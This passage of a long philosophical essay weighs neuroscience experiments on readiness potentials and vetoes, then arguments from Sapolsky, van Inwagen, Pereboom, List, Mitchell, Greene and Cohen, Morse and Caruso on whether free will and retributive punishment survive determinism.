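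A defender of step 2 can also reply that people would fail to report an unconscious decision. The experiment is good evidence that the start of the RP is not the start of a conscious intention, but it does not rule out that the brain had decided without the person's knowledge.

### Cancelling a movement

A better test of whether the brain has committed to an action is whether people can still stop. Libet thought people could consciously veto an action, so someone who feels an urge to hit another person could still hold back. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* notes that such a veto would preserve at least part of our moral responsibility, but would not help when doing right requires us to act.

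Schultze-Kraft and colleagues (2016) studied this question with a game between a person and a computer, which their research group describes in *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*. Ten people each pressed a button on the floor with one foot. They won a point if they pressed it while a light was green and lost a point if they pressed it after the light had turned red. At first the light turned red at random moments. The researchers used EEG recordings from that stage to train a program to recognise an approaching movement, and from then on the program turned the light red when it detected one. People won about two-thirds of trials when the light changed at random and about one-third when the program controlled it.

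Electrodes on the calf muscle showed when each movement began. When the light turned red more than about 200 ms before that point, people almost never moved. When it turned red later, they could not avoid starting to move, though they could sometimes stop before the foot reached the button. Schultze-Kraft and colleagues call this 200 ms mark the point of no return, and they expect it to vary from one trial to the next. Verbaarschot and colleagues report another estimate, about 130 ms, from Matsuhashi and Hallett's experiment with tones.

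Trials in which the light turned red and the person did nothing are ambiguous. The person may have cancelled a movement, or the program may have wrongly predicted one. The researchers looked for another sign of preparation in the EEG, a weakening of certain brain rhythms. They found it in these trials but not in those where the light had turned red at random, so at least some of the ambiguous trials were real cancellations. They also let the program make some predictions without changing the light. In many of those trials, it detected the movement more than 200 ms ahead and the person went on to press the button.

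The RP began more than a second before the movement, so people could still stop for most of that time. This is strong evidence against the idea that the movement becomes inevitable once the RP starts. It is weaker evidence against step 2, because a decision that someone later reverses was still a decision. The result fits the accumulator model easily, since on that model there is no decision to reverse until the activity reaches the threshold.

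The experiment does not show that people have the veto Libet described. The participants stopped because a light turned red, whereas Libet meant that people could stop themselves without a signal. On his corrected figures, people become aware of the urge about 150 ms before they move, which is around the point of no return. That would leave little time for a conscious veto, unless people can stop themselves faster than they can respond to a light. They would have enough time if they know what they are about to do a second or more in advance, as the tone experiments suggest.

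In *What does it mean to inhibit an Action?*, the philosopher Robert Reimer describes Libet's veto as immaterial, acting on the brain from outside, and says that many critics objected to this dualism. But a veto need not be immaterial. *Predict or classify*, a paper on predicting movements from brain signals, assumes that particular brain networks carry out the veto.

If so, we should expect earlier brain activity to also influence decisions to hold back. Filevich, Kühn and Haggard (2013), in *There Is No Free Won't*, looked for this in 13 people who pressed a key when a coloured circle appeared. Depending on the colour, they had to press at once, press after the shortest possible delay, or choose between the two. Before the circle appeared, the voltage was more negative when people went on to choose a fast press than when they chose to delay. There was no such difference when the circle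 told them what to do. Filevich and colleagues conclude that decisions to inhibit an action, like decisions to act, may depend on earlier unconscious activity.

The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. People in this experiment delayed a movement briefly and never cancelled one. The researchers classed a free choice as delayed if it was in the slower half of that person's responses, so some of the "decisions" to delay may just have been slow reactions. When they compared fast with delayed free choices directly, they found a significant difference in only one of the three 50 ms periods they examined (*p* = 0.024), and it would not have been significant after the simplest correction for running three tests.

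Schurger's click experiment suggests another explanation, because fast responses followed more negative voltage there too, even though participants were not choosing whether to be fast. But when Filevich and colleagues sorted the instructed trials by speed in the same way, the difference did not appear, so speed alone does not seem to account for it. With 13 participants, though, the absence of a difference is weak evidence.

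### Decisions that matter

In all these experiments people decided when to make a simple movement, and little or nothing depended on their choice. Courts are interested in decisions such as whether to rob a shop, which people make for reasons and which matter to them and to others.

Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019), in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, compared deliberate and arbitrary decisions in the same people. Twenty volunteers, all active in social causes, rated 50 charities and campaign groups, some on opposite sides of disputes such as gun control and abortion. They then saw the organisations in pairs and pressed a key with the left or right hand. In the deliberate trials they chose which organisation should get $1,000. In the arbitrary trials both organisations would get $500 whichever key they pressed. The researchers analysed data from 18 of the 20 volunteers.

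The volunteers took the deliberate choices seriously. They spent more than two seconds on each, compared with about one second on each arbitrary choice. When they had rated one organisation much higher than the other, they chose it 99% of the time. In the arbitrary trials, their presses matched their ratings about half the time, as expected by chance.

A clear RP preceded the arbitrary choices, but the researchers could not detect one before the deliberate choices. Over the last second before the key press, the average slope of the voltage was −1.9 before arbitrary choices and −0.28 before deliberate ones, about a seventh as steep. The downward slope was significant in 14 of the 18 people before arbitrary choices, but also in five before deliberate ones.

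Failing to detect an RP does not show that there was none, and the statistics here are less decisive than they appear from the headline finding. Researchers measure an RP against a baseline, a period they treat as zero. Maoz and colleagues originally used a period before the names of the causes appeared, and the Bayes factors for an RP before deliberate choices were inconclusive, at 0.47 for hard choices and 0.97 for easy ones. They then moved the baseline to between 1 and 0.5 seconds before the key press, which gave 0.332, just under the conventional cut-off of one third for evidence of absence. The new baseline also hides any RP that had already built up by then. The slopes are better evidence because they do not depend on a baseline, and their Bayes factors were 0.09 for hard choices and 0.31 for easy ones. The safest conclusion is that the RP is much weaker before deliberate choices and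 may be absent.

Deliberate choices take longer, which could have changed the recordings for reasons unrelated to deciding. So the researchers compared each person's faster deliberate choices with their slower arbitrary ones, which brought the average times to within a quarter of a second. The difference in the RP remained. The movement was the same in both conditions, and a later signal linked to moving a particular hand did not differ between them. If the RP only reflected preparation to press a key, it should have appeared before both kinds of choice.

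Maoz and colleagues explain the result by extending the accumulator model. They suggest that deliberate choices are determined by a process that weighs how much the person values each option, while arbitrary choices, where the options are equally good, are determined by a process that accumulates noise. The electrode they used for the RP would mainly pick up the noise process. Their simulations match the data, but they do not identify the brain region that does the weighing, which they call "Region X". They present the model as one possible explanation.

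The deliberate choices were also less weighty than they sound. The whole experiment produced only one $1,000 donation. A series of lotteries selected the choice that determined it, first within a block of nine trials, then among the 40 blocks and then among the 20 people. If the lotteries were even, any one choice had about one chance in 7,200 of directing the money. The volunteers still chose according to their values, but their choices were very different from a decision to commit a crime.

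The main consequence for step 2 is that findings about arbitrary choices may not apply to the choices for which we hold people responsible. This is a problem for Soon's findings as well as those about the RP, because his volunteers also chose between left and right for no reason. The activity his program detected may not appear before a choice that someone cares about.

The result does not show that conscious thought makes deliberate decisions, and Maoz and colleagues say so. They did not ask participants when they became aware of deciding, partly because watching a clock can alter the RP. They also expect some brain activity before every deliberate choice, including activity that represents how much a person values the options. A defender of step 2 could look for an unconscious decision in that activity, but would have to show that the activity had settled which organisation a person would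 choose while that person still believed the choice was open.

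## From prior causes to the denial of free will

People who deny free will can give up step 2 of the argument without weakening their case much. Robert Sapolsky, a neuroscientist at Stanford University, argues against free will in his widely reviewed book *Determined* (2023) but hardly relies on Libet. As Rome reports in *Do We Have Free Will?* (2025), Sapolsky concludes only that some measures of brain activity are "moderately predictive" of behaviour in fairly artificial circumstances. His argument is about where intentions come from.

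### Where the robber's intention came from

Sapolsky would agree that the robber in the corner shop meant to take the money, but he would ask how the man came to have that intention. Part of the answer lies in his brain a second earlier, his hormone levels that morning, and whatever happened to him as a child. Earlier causes include his parents' income, conditions in the womb, his genes, and even whether his ancestors were farmers or herders. The robber chose none of these causes. In *Determined*, a critical review with the same title as Sapolsky's book, the philosopher John Martin Fischer quotes Sapolsky's summary that we are "nothing more or less than the cumulative biological and environmental luck" that brought us to this moment.

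Sapolsky asks readers to picture a graduate at a graduation ceremony and a man emptying the bins at the back. He says that if the man had had the graduate's genes, womb and childhood, including the piano lessons, and the graduate had had his, the two would have swapped places. This is what Sapolsky means by determinism.

Sapolsky thinks blame and punishment are unjustified, and that the state should detain dangerous people only to protect others, as it would quarantine the sick. He admires much about Norway's treatment of Anders Breivik, who murdered 69 people at a summer camp and is serving his sentence in three rooms with a kitchen and a treadmill. (One survivor said that Norway should release Breivik after twenty-one years if he was no longer dangerous.) Sapolsky thinks praise is unjustified too, since the graduate did not earn his good fortune. *Determined by Robert Sapolsky*, in *Philosophy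 Now*, notes the similarity to John Rawls's theory of justice and says that only chance separates the two lives.

Sapolsky thinks we can live without blaming people for their actions because we have already stopped blaming some people. People once blamed those who had epilepsy or schizophrenia, and stopped as they learned the causes. He argues that if every action has causes, we should expect to find them eventually, so we may as well stop blaming anyone now.

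Fischer calls this a hasty generalisation. A seizure, like the tumour in Eagleman's example, matters because of the ability it takes away. The robbery had causes too, but they worked through the man's reasoning about his debt. (The legal scholar Stephen Morse calls the belief that causes excuse by themselves the "psycholegal error".)

### What neuroscience adds

Sapolsky can describe the causes of behaviour in far more detail than earlier determinists could, but this does not show that determinism is true. Determinism is a claim about the laws of nature, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003) reports continuing disagreement about whether quantum physics has refuted it. Neuroscientists work at a much coarser scale. Lavazza's *Free Will and Neuroscience* (2016) notes that the signalling they can observe between nerve cells is not strictly deterministic.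 The variation might come from genuine chance or from causes too small to see, and neuroscientists cannot determine which from brain recordings.

The argument is also much older than the evidence. In 1770 Baron d'Holbach compared a person to a swimmer carried along by the current. Kieran Setiya's newsletter *Reader's Digest* (2025) quotes a review of Sapolsky by the historian Jessica Riskin, who traces modern determinism to Pierre-Simon Laplace's claim in 1814 that each state of the universe fixes the next. Riskin then asks readers to guess whether Sapolsky or John Calvin wrote each of a set of passages. Sapolsky stopped believing in free will as a teenager, so the research in his book cannot have persuaded him.

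The detail does make the idea more vivid. Readers can easily grant in the abstract that everything has a cause, but find it harder to feel in charge after pages about stress hormones and the developing brain. Fischer wonders whether this shift is only a framing effect, a change in judgement caused by the presentation of the facts rather than the facts themselves.

Sapolsky also needs a reason to think that causes rule out free will, and Fischer's main complaint is that Sapolsky builds this claim into his definition of free will. Sapolsky says that to establish free will, someone must show him a neuron that is "a causeless cause". Alfred Mele thinks this sets the bar "absurdly high". The test is also odd, because a neuron that fired for no reason would not make anyone free. Philosophers have better arguments that determinism rules out free will, and those arguments do not depend on Sapolsky's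 definition.

### The consequence argument

The best-known argument is the consequence argument, which Peter van Inwagen set out in detail in 1983. Let *H* be the complete state of the world at some moment before there were any people, and let *L* be all the laws of nature.

1. If determinism is true, *H* and *L* together logically guarantee that the man robs the shop.
2. Nobody has ever had any choice about whether *H* and *L* are both true.
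3. If nobody has a choice about one thing, and it logically guarantees another, then nobody has a choice about the other.
4. So if determinism is true, nobody, including the man, ever had a choice about whether he robbed the shop.

Premise 2 combines the past and the laws to avoid a problem in van Inwagen's original argument, which took them separately. That argument used a rule which implies that if nobody has a choice about each of two things, nobody has a choice about the pair. In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson showed that this is wrong. If nobody tosses a fair coin, though someone could have, then nobody had a choice about its not landing heads, because nobody can make a fair coin land heads. The same goes for tails. But someone did have a choice about its landing neither way, since they could have tossed it. Van Inwagen accepted the point.

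Some compatibilists reject premise 3. They argue that if "could" has a conditional meaning like Moore's, the man could have walked away, even though no amount of trying would have changed the past or the laws of nature. Incompatibilists reply that premise 3 is more plausible than this account of "could", which even many compatibilists have abandoned.

David Lewis gave a subtler reply in 1981. If determinism is true and the man had walked past the shop, the past or the laws would have been at least slightly different, but it does not follow that he would have made them different. Lewis claims only that the man was able to walk past, though he would have done so only if the past or the laws had been different. Premise 2 is true if it means that nobody can cause the past or the laws to change. But the argument works only if it means that nobody can do anything that would require them to be different,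 and Lewis denies that.

This lets the compatibilist avoid claiming that people have magical powers, but Cyr and Gilley (2025) point out in *No Easy Compatibilism* that most of us think the actual past and the actual laws of nature limit what we can do now. If they do, saying that the man could have walked past "if the past had been different" sounds more like an admission that he could not.

Fischer offers a third response. He thinks the man may deserve blame even if the argument succeeds and he could not have done otherwise. The idea goes back to a 1969 paper by Harry Frankfurt. Suppose the drug dealer has secretly fitted the man with a device that would force him to go through with the robbery if he began to waver. He never wavers, so the device does nothing. He could not have avoided robbing the shop, but he did it for exactly the reasons he would have had without the device, so it is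 hard to see why the device should excuse him.

### A brain that responds to reasons

According to Fischer, we should ask whether the process that actually produced the robbery responds to reasons. If the man would have put the knife away had a police officer been in the shop, and would have stayed at home had a friend paid off the dealer, then his decision came from a process that takes account of reasons, though he acted on bad ones. Someone who would have grabbed the money even with the officer watching looks more like the victim of a compulsion. A determined process can pass this test, just as a thermostat responds to the temperature although its parts determine what it does.

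Compatibilists are not alarmed that the brain makes our decisions. Scientific American's *Free Will Is Only an Illusion if You Are, Too* answers people who feel subject to their own brain activity with "'We' are our brain." Daniel Dennett made a similar point in *Elbow Room* (1984), where he argued that a person who defines himself narrowly enough can treat almost anything as external to him. The early brain activity Libet recorded seems to belong to someone else only if we picture the person as a small observer separate from his neurons.

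That answers the feeling of being a puppet, but as a test of responsibility it would hold too many people responsible. Kenneth Parks's brain was his own when he drove to his in-laws' house asleep, and the jury still acquitted him. The compatibilist has to distinguish Parks from the robber by their responsiveness to reasons.

Mele has compared kinds of free will to grades of petrol. The regular grade is the ability to make informed, rational decisions without undue force. The middle grade also requires that the person could have decided differently given the same past and laws of nature. The premium grade requires a soul. Mele does not say which grade people need to deserve praise or blame, but he thinks no experiment has ruled out either of the first two, and that scientists who deny free will often have something like the premium grade in mind.

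Neuroscience could still threaten the regular grade of free will by showing that people's reasons have no influence on what they do and only explain it afterwards. This would be a serious problem for compatibilists, but the experiments on arbitrary finger movements come nowhere near showing it. Brain research may show that some people respond to reasons much less well than courts assume, which would be an argument for excusing them, but not everybody.

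One recent reply to Sapolsky, *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain* (Wittmann, Montemayor and Dorato, 2025), considers self-control that develops over years. It follows the Stoics, who believed in both determinism and freedom. Someone may crave a drug and also want to be rid of the craving. With enough practice they can weaken it, and the more they can do this, the freer they are. Wittmann and colleagues think studies of single button presses miss this kind of control altogether.

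They say that they assume compatibilism from the start. They also grant that how much discipline a person develops depends on his upbringing and the people and books he comes across. Sapolsky can take this as support, since the robber did not choose those influences either. The reply helps against fatalism, the belief that what we decide makes no difference. According to the essay *Determinism is not Fatalism*, Riskin accuses determinists of treating people as passive objects of their fate. But decisions can be causes under determinism. If the man's practice changes him, it does so whether or not earlier events led him to take it up.

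### Pereboom's manipulation argument

Sceptics can accept most of this and still deny that the robber deserves to suffer. Derk Pereboom argues for this in his 2001 book *Living Without Free Will* and later work, using the case of Professor Plum, who kills Ms White for his own advantage. Plum wants to kill her, approves of wanting to, and would have refrained if he had seen strong enough reasons against it. He meets all the conditions that leading compatibilists set.

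Pereboom then varies Plum's history. In the first version, neuroscientists press a button that makes Plum reason selfishly just before he decides. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life to reason this way often. In the third, his family and community trained him so rigorously that he could not help becoming selfish. In the last, Plum is an ordinary man in a deterministic world. Pereboom thinks Plum does not deserve blame in the first version, and that no later version differs in a way that could make him deserve it.

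1. If other people manipulate someone into a decision that he could not have avoided, he does not deserve blame for it, even if he meets the compatibilist's conditions.
2. Ordinary determinism does not differ from such manipulation in any way that matters to desert.
3. So if determinism is true, nobody deserves blame.

The obvious reply is to reject premise 2, because the neuroscientists took over Plum's reasoning and nobody does this to an ordinary murderer. This is persuasive when they control him with a button, but less so when they program him and then leave him to reason for himself for the rest of his life. Mele's case is even harder. A goddess in a deterministic world creates a zygote, knowing that the adult it becomes will do a certain thing thirty years later. Nobody interferes with him after the zygote is created. If he does not deserve blame for what he does, it is hard to say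 why someone with the same cells and the same life would deserve blame merely because no goddess had planned the act.

Other compatibilists reject premise 1. Coates, in *Manipulation and Hard Compatibilism*, accepts that some victims of manipulation are free and responsible, and argues that this is less implausible than it sounds. Michael McKenna has pointed out that Pereboom's series of cases can also be read in reverse. Most people would blame ordinary Plum, and if no step between the cases makes a difference, they should still blame him in the case with the button.

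So the argument shows that the cases deserve the same verdict, but not whether Plum is responsible in all of them or in none. Pereboom replies that we blame ordinary Plum partly because we do not notice the causes of his behaviour, and that the neuroscientists' manipulation makes such causes noticeable. Sapolsky's long catalogue of causes may contribute to the argument in the same way. But a hidden controller might also distract us from how much of the reasoning was Plum's own. Neuroscience cannot settle whether we should trust our reaction to the ordinary case or to the manipulated one.

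Sceptics often add that nobody is the ultimate source of their actions. Compatibilists object that no one could meet this standard, since a choice without earlier causes would come from nowhere. That is a good objection to libertarians, who think people do meet the standard, but not to sceptics, who can agree that any desert that depends on meeting it is impossible.

### List: choices open to the person

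Christian List argues that free will requires a person to really have several options, and he thinks people do have them even if physical determinism is true.

Suppose the man is standing outside the shop, undecided. Many slightly different brain states would count as being undecided in this way. By the laws of physics, one of them, *a*, always leads to his going in, and another, *b*, always leads to his walking home. A physical description of his exact state therefore allows only one future, while a psychological description of him as an undecided man with a debt and a knife fits both states and allows two. Determinism at the level of physics is therefore consistent with openness at the level of psychology.

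List knows that this may sound like mere ignorance about the man's brain. He replies that economists, psychologists and anthropologists cannot explain what people do without treating them as choosing between options. He thinks we should believe in whatever our best explanations need, as long as it fits the rest of science. We do not think ecosystems are less real than electrons just because they involve large numbers of particles. He sees no good reason to judge which possibilities are real by physics alone.

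Cyr and Gilley published the most direct answer in November 2025. They imagine a video game in which two different states of the code can produce the same scene on the screen. The player thinks she can bring about either of two endings, but the code is in a state that leads to only one. If she found this out, she would be right to conclude that the other ending had never been open to her. In the same way, the man outside the shop was in state *a*. To say that he could have walked home, List has to ignore that fact about the past, and he must then give the same defence as Lewis.

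Their objection is strong. It shows that psychological possibility does not establish that the man could have taken up that possibility that evening, and blame depends on whether he could have. The objection does not refute the idea that psychological possibility is useful, or even real.

List's openness doesn't give the man any more control either. Suppose two men share every belief, desire and intention, but one goes in and the other walks home. They differ in the exact state of their neurons, which neither man knows about or chose. At the psychological level, this is luck. List can reply that mental states still cause what people do, and that a person's reasons usually support the choice. That is true, but the control then comes from the reasons, which ordinary compatibilists already take into account. This may matter less to List than to others, since he rejects retribution anyway.

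### Mitchell: choices open in nature

Kevin Mitchell, who teaches genetics and neuroscience at Trinity College Dublin, denies determinism. In *Free Agents* (2023), he argues that physics leaves the future partly open, so the behaviour of atoms and the chemistry of nerve cells do not fully determine what an animal does next. On his account, natural selection produced animals that use this openness to their advantage, with nervous systems that assess what is happening and act on what it means for them. An animal's goals and beliefs, which depend on how its neurons are connected, help to determine what it does. Fischer quotes Mitchell's conclusion that no science undermines our "capacity for conscious, rational control of our actions", and that we should go on holding people responsible.

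Sapolsky accepts that quantum physics involves randomness but denies that it could give us free will. In the accumulator model, noise helps determine when a finger moves, but we would not call that control. Lavazza argues similarly that a man who rolls a die to decide whom to marry has not freely chosen his wife.

Mitchell answers with an old idea of William James's, that chance helps to produce possible actions but the person selects among them. Chance may explain why the man thought of robbing the shop that evening and not of borrowing from his sister. But he considered the options that had occurred to him and chose the robbery for his own reasons.

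This keeps chance out of the final choice but removes much of the benefit of including chance at all. If the man's reasons settled his choice once he had his list of options, he would have done otherwise only if a different list had come to mind, and he did not control which options came to mind. If his reasons did not settle it, chance still played a part in the final choice.

The libertarian Robert Kane prefers the second possibility. He imagines that the man was torn between paying the dealer and staying honest, and was trying to do both. Kane argues that whichever effort succeeds, the man has done something he was trying to do, for his own reasons, so the outcome is his even though it could have gone the other way. This is the best reply to the charge that an open choice is mere luck, and it shows that chance need not destroy control. Pereboom objects that chance does not add control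 either, because nothing about the man settles which effort succeeds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the man's reasons also have earlier causes, so Kane's man is no more the ultimate source of his choice than Sapolsky's is.

Mitchell could say that the man's goals are partly the result of his own earlier choices. Sapolsky would then ask about the goals behind those choices, and so on back to childhood. The most plausible part of Mitchell's argument is that people can control what they do by reasoning about it. A compatibilist can accept that without taking a view about quantum physics.

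## From the denial of free will to the end of retribution

According to step 4, retribution must be abandoned if the sceptics are right that nobody has the free will that desert requires. The best-known case for this is *For the law, neuroscience changes nothing and everything*, by the Princeton psychologists Joshua Greene and Jonathan Cohen. They predict that neuroscience will gradually persuade the public to give up retribution, and argue that the public would be right to do so. The prediction could be wrong even if the argument is sound, and people might give up retribution for bad reasons.

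### Why neuroscience changes nothing

Greene and Cohen begin by agreeing with Stephen Morse that criminal law, as written, can accommodate whatever neuroscience discovers. The law requires only that people have a modest general ability to act rationally, and nothing in neuroscience suggests that most people lack it. Greene and Cohen think that if any science could show that people are thoroughly irrational, it would be one that studies behaviour directly.

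But the law also depends on public support, and Greene and Cohen think the public cares instead about whether the crime was really the defendant's doing or that of his genes, his upbringing or his brain. That question makes sense only if the defendant is something separate from all three. They find this assumption even among experts. Jonathan Pincus, who studies violence and the brain, compared a person's will to a composer and the brain to an orchestra, so that either could be at fault for a bad performance. Greene and Cohen reply that the brain is both the composer and the orchestra.

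On this account, the law's official doctrine is compatibilist, but the public accepts it because of a libertarian sense of justice. Neuroscience could destroy that reason for accepting the doctrine without threatening the doctrine itself.

### Mr Puppet

Greene and Cohen illustrate the gap with a story about Mr Puppet, a man scientists designed to become a criminal. He murders someone when a drug deal goes wrong. At his trial, the lead scientist testifies that he chose every gene in Mr Puppet's body and scripted every important event in his life. He picked a mother who would let the baby cry for hours, and told the teachers and friends what to say. He says that about 95% of the people he has designed turn out as he planned.

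Mr Puppet is as rational as any other murderer, so the law would hold him fully responsible. Greene and Cohen expect us to find this unfair, though we would not want him released. They argue that genes, environment and chance physical events together determine what everyone does, and that nobody controls these causes. Mr Puppet differs from other defendants in that someone intended him to turn out as he did, but Greene and Cohen think this is irrelevant to his freedom. If they are right, none of us is freer than he is.

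The story of Mr Puppet works much like Pereboom's case of Professor Plum, and compatibilists can answer it in the same ways. But Greene and Cohen also use it as evidence about psychology. If we pity Mr Puppet while knowing that he is rational, our sense of desert must depend on more than rationality.

In *Will Retributivism Die and Will Neuroscience Kill It?*, Fileva and Tresan (2015) accept that a humane court would be more lenient with Mr Puppet, but they deny that the rest of us are like him. Genes and upbringing rarely come close to guaranteeing a murder. Their example is Nathan Leopold and Richard Loeb, two rich and brilliant teenagers who had none of the usual risk factors but murdered a 14-year-old boy in 1924. A determinist can accept this, since a crime can have causes that nobody has identified.

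Believers in free will have a better point about the 5% of cases in which the scientist fails. Greene and Cohen seem to treat these as gaps in his knowledge, but a believer could say that some of those people thought about it and decided not to kill anyone.

We may also pity Mr Puppet for the simpler reason that the scientist's testimony gives the jury someone else to blame. Greene and Cohen would have a stronger case if people felt the same pity after reading about the same genes and childhood with no scientist involved.

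### Why neuroscience is supposed to change everything

Philosophers have argued against libertarian free will for centuries without much effect on the courts. Greene and Cohen expect neuroscience to have more influence because it can show people the mechanisms behind their behaviour. Every influence on behaviour, from genes to a grandmother's advice, has to work through the brain, so they call the brain a bottleneck that science is making transparent.

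They imagine watching a film of your own brain as you choose between soup and salad. The neurons pushing for soup are red and those pushing for salad are blue. You slow the film down and find the moment when the blue neurons win and make you ask for the salad. Future jurors may grow up with such scanners in their classrooms. Faced with a man who killed his wife in a jealous rage, they would still want the law to punish him for practical reasons, but would see no point in asking whether he truly deserved it. (Greene and Cohen do not claim that scanners will be able to predict every choice. They think it is enough for people to see that choosing is a mechanical process.)

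### The psycholegal error and brain overclaim

In *Brain Overclaim Syndrome and Criminal Responsibility*, Morse (2006) makes two objections to arguments of this kind. The first is that they commit the "fundamental psycholegal error" of treating a cause as an excuse in itself. All behaviour has causes, so if causes excused anyone they would excuse everyone. A lawyer who shows that a cyst in his client's brain helped to cause a killing must also show that it left the client unable to reason. That inability would excuse the client equally if psychological trauma had caused it.

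The second objection is a mock diagnosis, "Brain Overclaim Syndrome", for people who draw legal conclusions that brain findings cannot support. Morse's example is *Roper v. Simmons*, the 2005 case in which the US Supreme Court abolished the death penalty for murders committed before the age of eighteen. Medical and psychological associations had told the court that adolescents' brains are still developing. Morse opposes the death penalty, but he thought this evidence added very little. Behavioural studies had already established that adolescents are more impulsive and more easily led than adults. If they behaved just like adults, their immature brains would not make them less responsible. Brain scans also cannot settle how large a difference in behaviour should change the punishment, because that is a moral question.

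Morse's objection about the psycholegal error is a good reply to a lawyer who wants to excuse one client and leave everybody else responsible. It does not refute Greene and Cohen, who think that nobody deserves punishment. Morse recognises this and distinguishes internal arguments, which are about who is responsible given that some people are, from external arguments, which are meant to show that nobody is. He calls the external argument from determinism "perfectly respectable", but says that nobody can prove it and that for now only internal arguments have a chance of changing the law.

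Greene and Cohen accept that the error is a mistake about the law as written, but they think people keep making it because it reflects what they really believe about blame. Researchers have tested this claim about public opinion.

### Do people think that determinism excludes blame?

Nichols and Knobe (2007), in *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, described a universe in which earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including human decisions. When they asked in general whether anyone in that universe could be fully responsible for their actions, 86% of people said no. But when they asked about a particular person who had committed a shocking crime, most people said that he was responsible. Eddy Nahmias and colleagues had also found that most students would blame a murderer in a deterministic world.

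Answers to the general question are similar elsewhere. Why Evolution Is True's *Does the average person believe in determinism, free will, and moral responsibility?* (2014) describes a study that asked 231 students at universities in several countries this question. Almost all of them also believed that people in our own world could have decided differently.

These answers give Greene and Cohen some support, since many people reject responsibility under determinism when they think about it in general terms. It is less clear what those people take determinism to mean, and Nahmias and Dylan Murray have argued that many confuse it with fatalism. In *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?* (The Experimental Philosophy Blog, 2025), Joshua Knobe objects to the idea that researchers should keep adjusting their materials until people give answers that philosophers find more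 respectable.

The result hardest to reconcile with the prediction is from a 2008 study by Adina Roskies and Shaun Nichols. Some participants read that scientists had come to believe that our universe is deterministic, and others read the same about a different universe. Participants were more willing to say that people were responsible when the universe was ours. People seem to find it harder to give up blame in the world they share with those they blame than in an imaginary one.

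Fileva and Tresan suggest that people who blame the murderer in a deterministic world may not be compatibilists. They may believe that determinism rules out responsibility but refuse to accept the consequences. Greene and Cohen expect people to stop blaming once they see how the brain works. Whichever explanation is right, that prediction fails if people would sooner give up a general principle than stop blaming a murderer. Jurors who saw the soup-and-salad film would also see photographs of the victim, and might blame the defendant anyway.

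The surveys are limited because they record what people, often students, say after reading a paragraph or two, whereas Greene and Cohen are talking about people who have grown up with the technology. Other experiments have tested whether reading such claims makes people punish less.

### Will neuroscience end retribution?

Fileva and Tresan want retribution to end but doubt that neuroscience will end it. One of them described the soup-and-salad film to a class of about forty students, and none seemed to think it would convince them that the choice was determined. Perhaps, they say, the salad neurons win *because* you choose the salad. They also think a mechanical picture of criminals could make people less kind, since someone who believes criminals are purely evil may come to see them as evil machines.

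Fileva and Tresan expect compassion to matter more. People become less vindictive when they know an offender's life story, when they see what prison does to him, and when they no longer fear him. Fileva and Tresan compare this with the decline of racism, which they think owes little to biological discoveries about race. Their account is plausible, but it relies on Steven Pinker's general history of declining violence, and they offer no direct evidence that changes in punishment follow the same pattern.

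The record since 2004 does not favour Greene and Cohen's prediction either. In *Justice without Retribution*, Caruso (2018) reports that the American Law Institute had recently made desert the dominant principle for sentencing in its Model Penal Code, which American states use as a guide. Caruso also reports that several countries have moved away from retribution to some extent. Greene and Cohen set no date for their prediction, so this evidence does not refute it.

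Greene and Cohen also make a more modest version of the prediction. Space is curved, but we can shop for groceries as if it were flat, and we need the correct theory only for something like planning a space flight. They say we could likewise go on resenting one another in daily life and drop the idea of desert only when we write criminal laws or decide whether to execute someone. Caruso similarly distinguishes the anger we feel at the moment someone hurts us from the considered judgements behind a legal system.

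This is easier to believe, but it is hard to reconcile with Greene and Cohen's premise that the law is legitimate only if it reflects the public's moral intuitions. If those intuitions stay retributive, a penal code written by people who have learned to set them aside would lose the public support that their premise requires.

### Desert without libertarian free will

Even if the prediction came true, people might be making a mistake. The 86% who rejected responsibility in a deterministic universe show what most people think desert requires, but most people could be wrong about that.

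Michael Moore, whose compatibilist account of choice List adopts as a starting point, is a leading defender of retribution. He thinks the only reason to punish offenders is that they deserve it, and in a passage Caruso quotes, he calls deterrence and the other benefits "a happy surplus". Moore denies that desert depends on uncaused choices. In his 1985 article *Causation and the Excuses*, he argues that whether the law excuses an act does not depend on how much we know about its causes. We excuse people who had no fair chance to choose otherwise, and someone can have that chance even if his choice had causes.

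Moore bases his positive case for desert on guilt. In a 1987 essay, he asks readers to imagine having committed a brutal murder. He hopes he would feel so guilty that no punishment would seem more than he deserved. If that feeling would be right in his own case, he thinks, it would be arrogant to deny that other murderers deserve the same.

A sceptic can answer that guilt might rest on the same illusion as blame, and that sorrow and a wish to make amends would be enough. Feeling that you have done something terrible is also different from deserving to suffer for it. Moore's argument will not convert a sceptic, but it does expose a gap in Greene and Cohen's. They argue that retribution depends on "magical mental causation", but Moore's version does not. They still need the Mr Puppet thought experiment, or an argument such as Pereboom's, to show that ordinary choices are not enough to make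 someone deserve punishment.

Others reject retribution without denying free will. Fileva and Tresan think that even if an offender deserves to suffer, we might have no reason to make him suffer, because his welfare matters as much as anyone else's. They also point out that people can deserve things they have not earned through their choices. An abused child deserves better, and we could say that every prisoner deserves humane treatment because he is human.

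### The argument from uncertainty

Caruso is a sceptic about free will, but he thinks retribution is unjustified even if scepticism is unproved. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Punishment does people serious harm, and a justification for doing serious harm must meet a high standard of proof.
2. Retributivists justify the harm by claiming that offenders deserve it in the basic sense.
3. That claim faces strong objections that nobody has resolved, so it falls far short of the standard.
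4. So retributive punishment is unjustified.

To support the first premise, Caruso points out that criminal courts require proof of guilt beyond reasonable doubt because the defendant's liberty is at stake. Following the legal scholar Michael Corrado, he extends this reasoning to theories. The side with the better evidence should win a purely philosophical debate, but when people will suffer if one side is wrong, that side should have to meet a standard of proof that reflects the harm. We would likewise condemn a newspaper that ruined someone's career with a story it had not checked.

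Different theories of free will fail the test at different points. Libertarians such as Robert Kane say only that the brain might work as their theory requires. Caruso thinks it would be "akin to moral malpractice" to imprison people on the chance that quantum events occur at the right moment in the right neurons. Compatibilists and sceptics agree that the robber responds to reasons but disagree about whether this is enough for him to deserve suffering. Caruso thinks the consequence and manipulation arguments cast serious doubt on whether it is.

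He adds that some philosophers seem to believe in moral responsibility more firmly than their arguments justify. For example, Peter van Inwagen, the author of the consequence argument, has said that he would become a compatibilist if science proved determinism.

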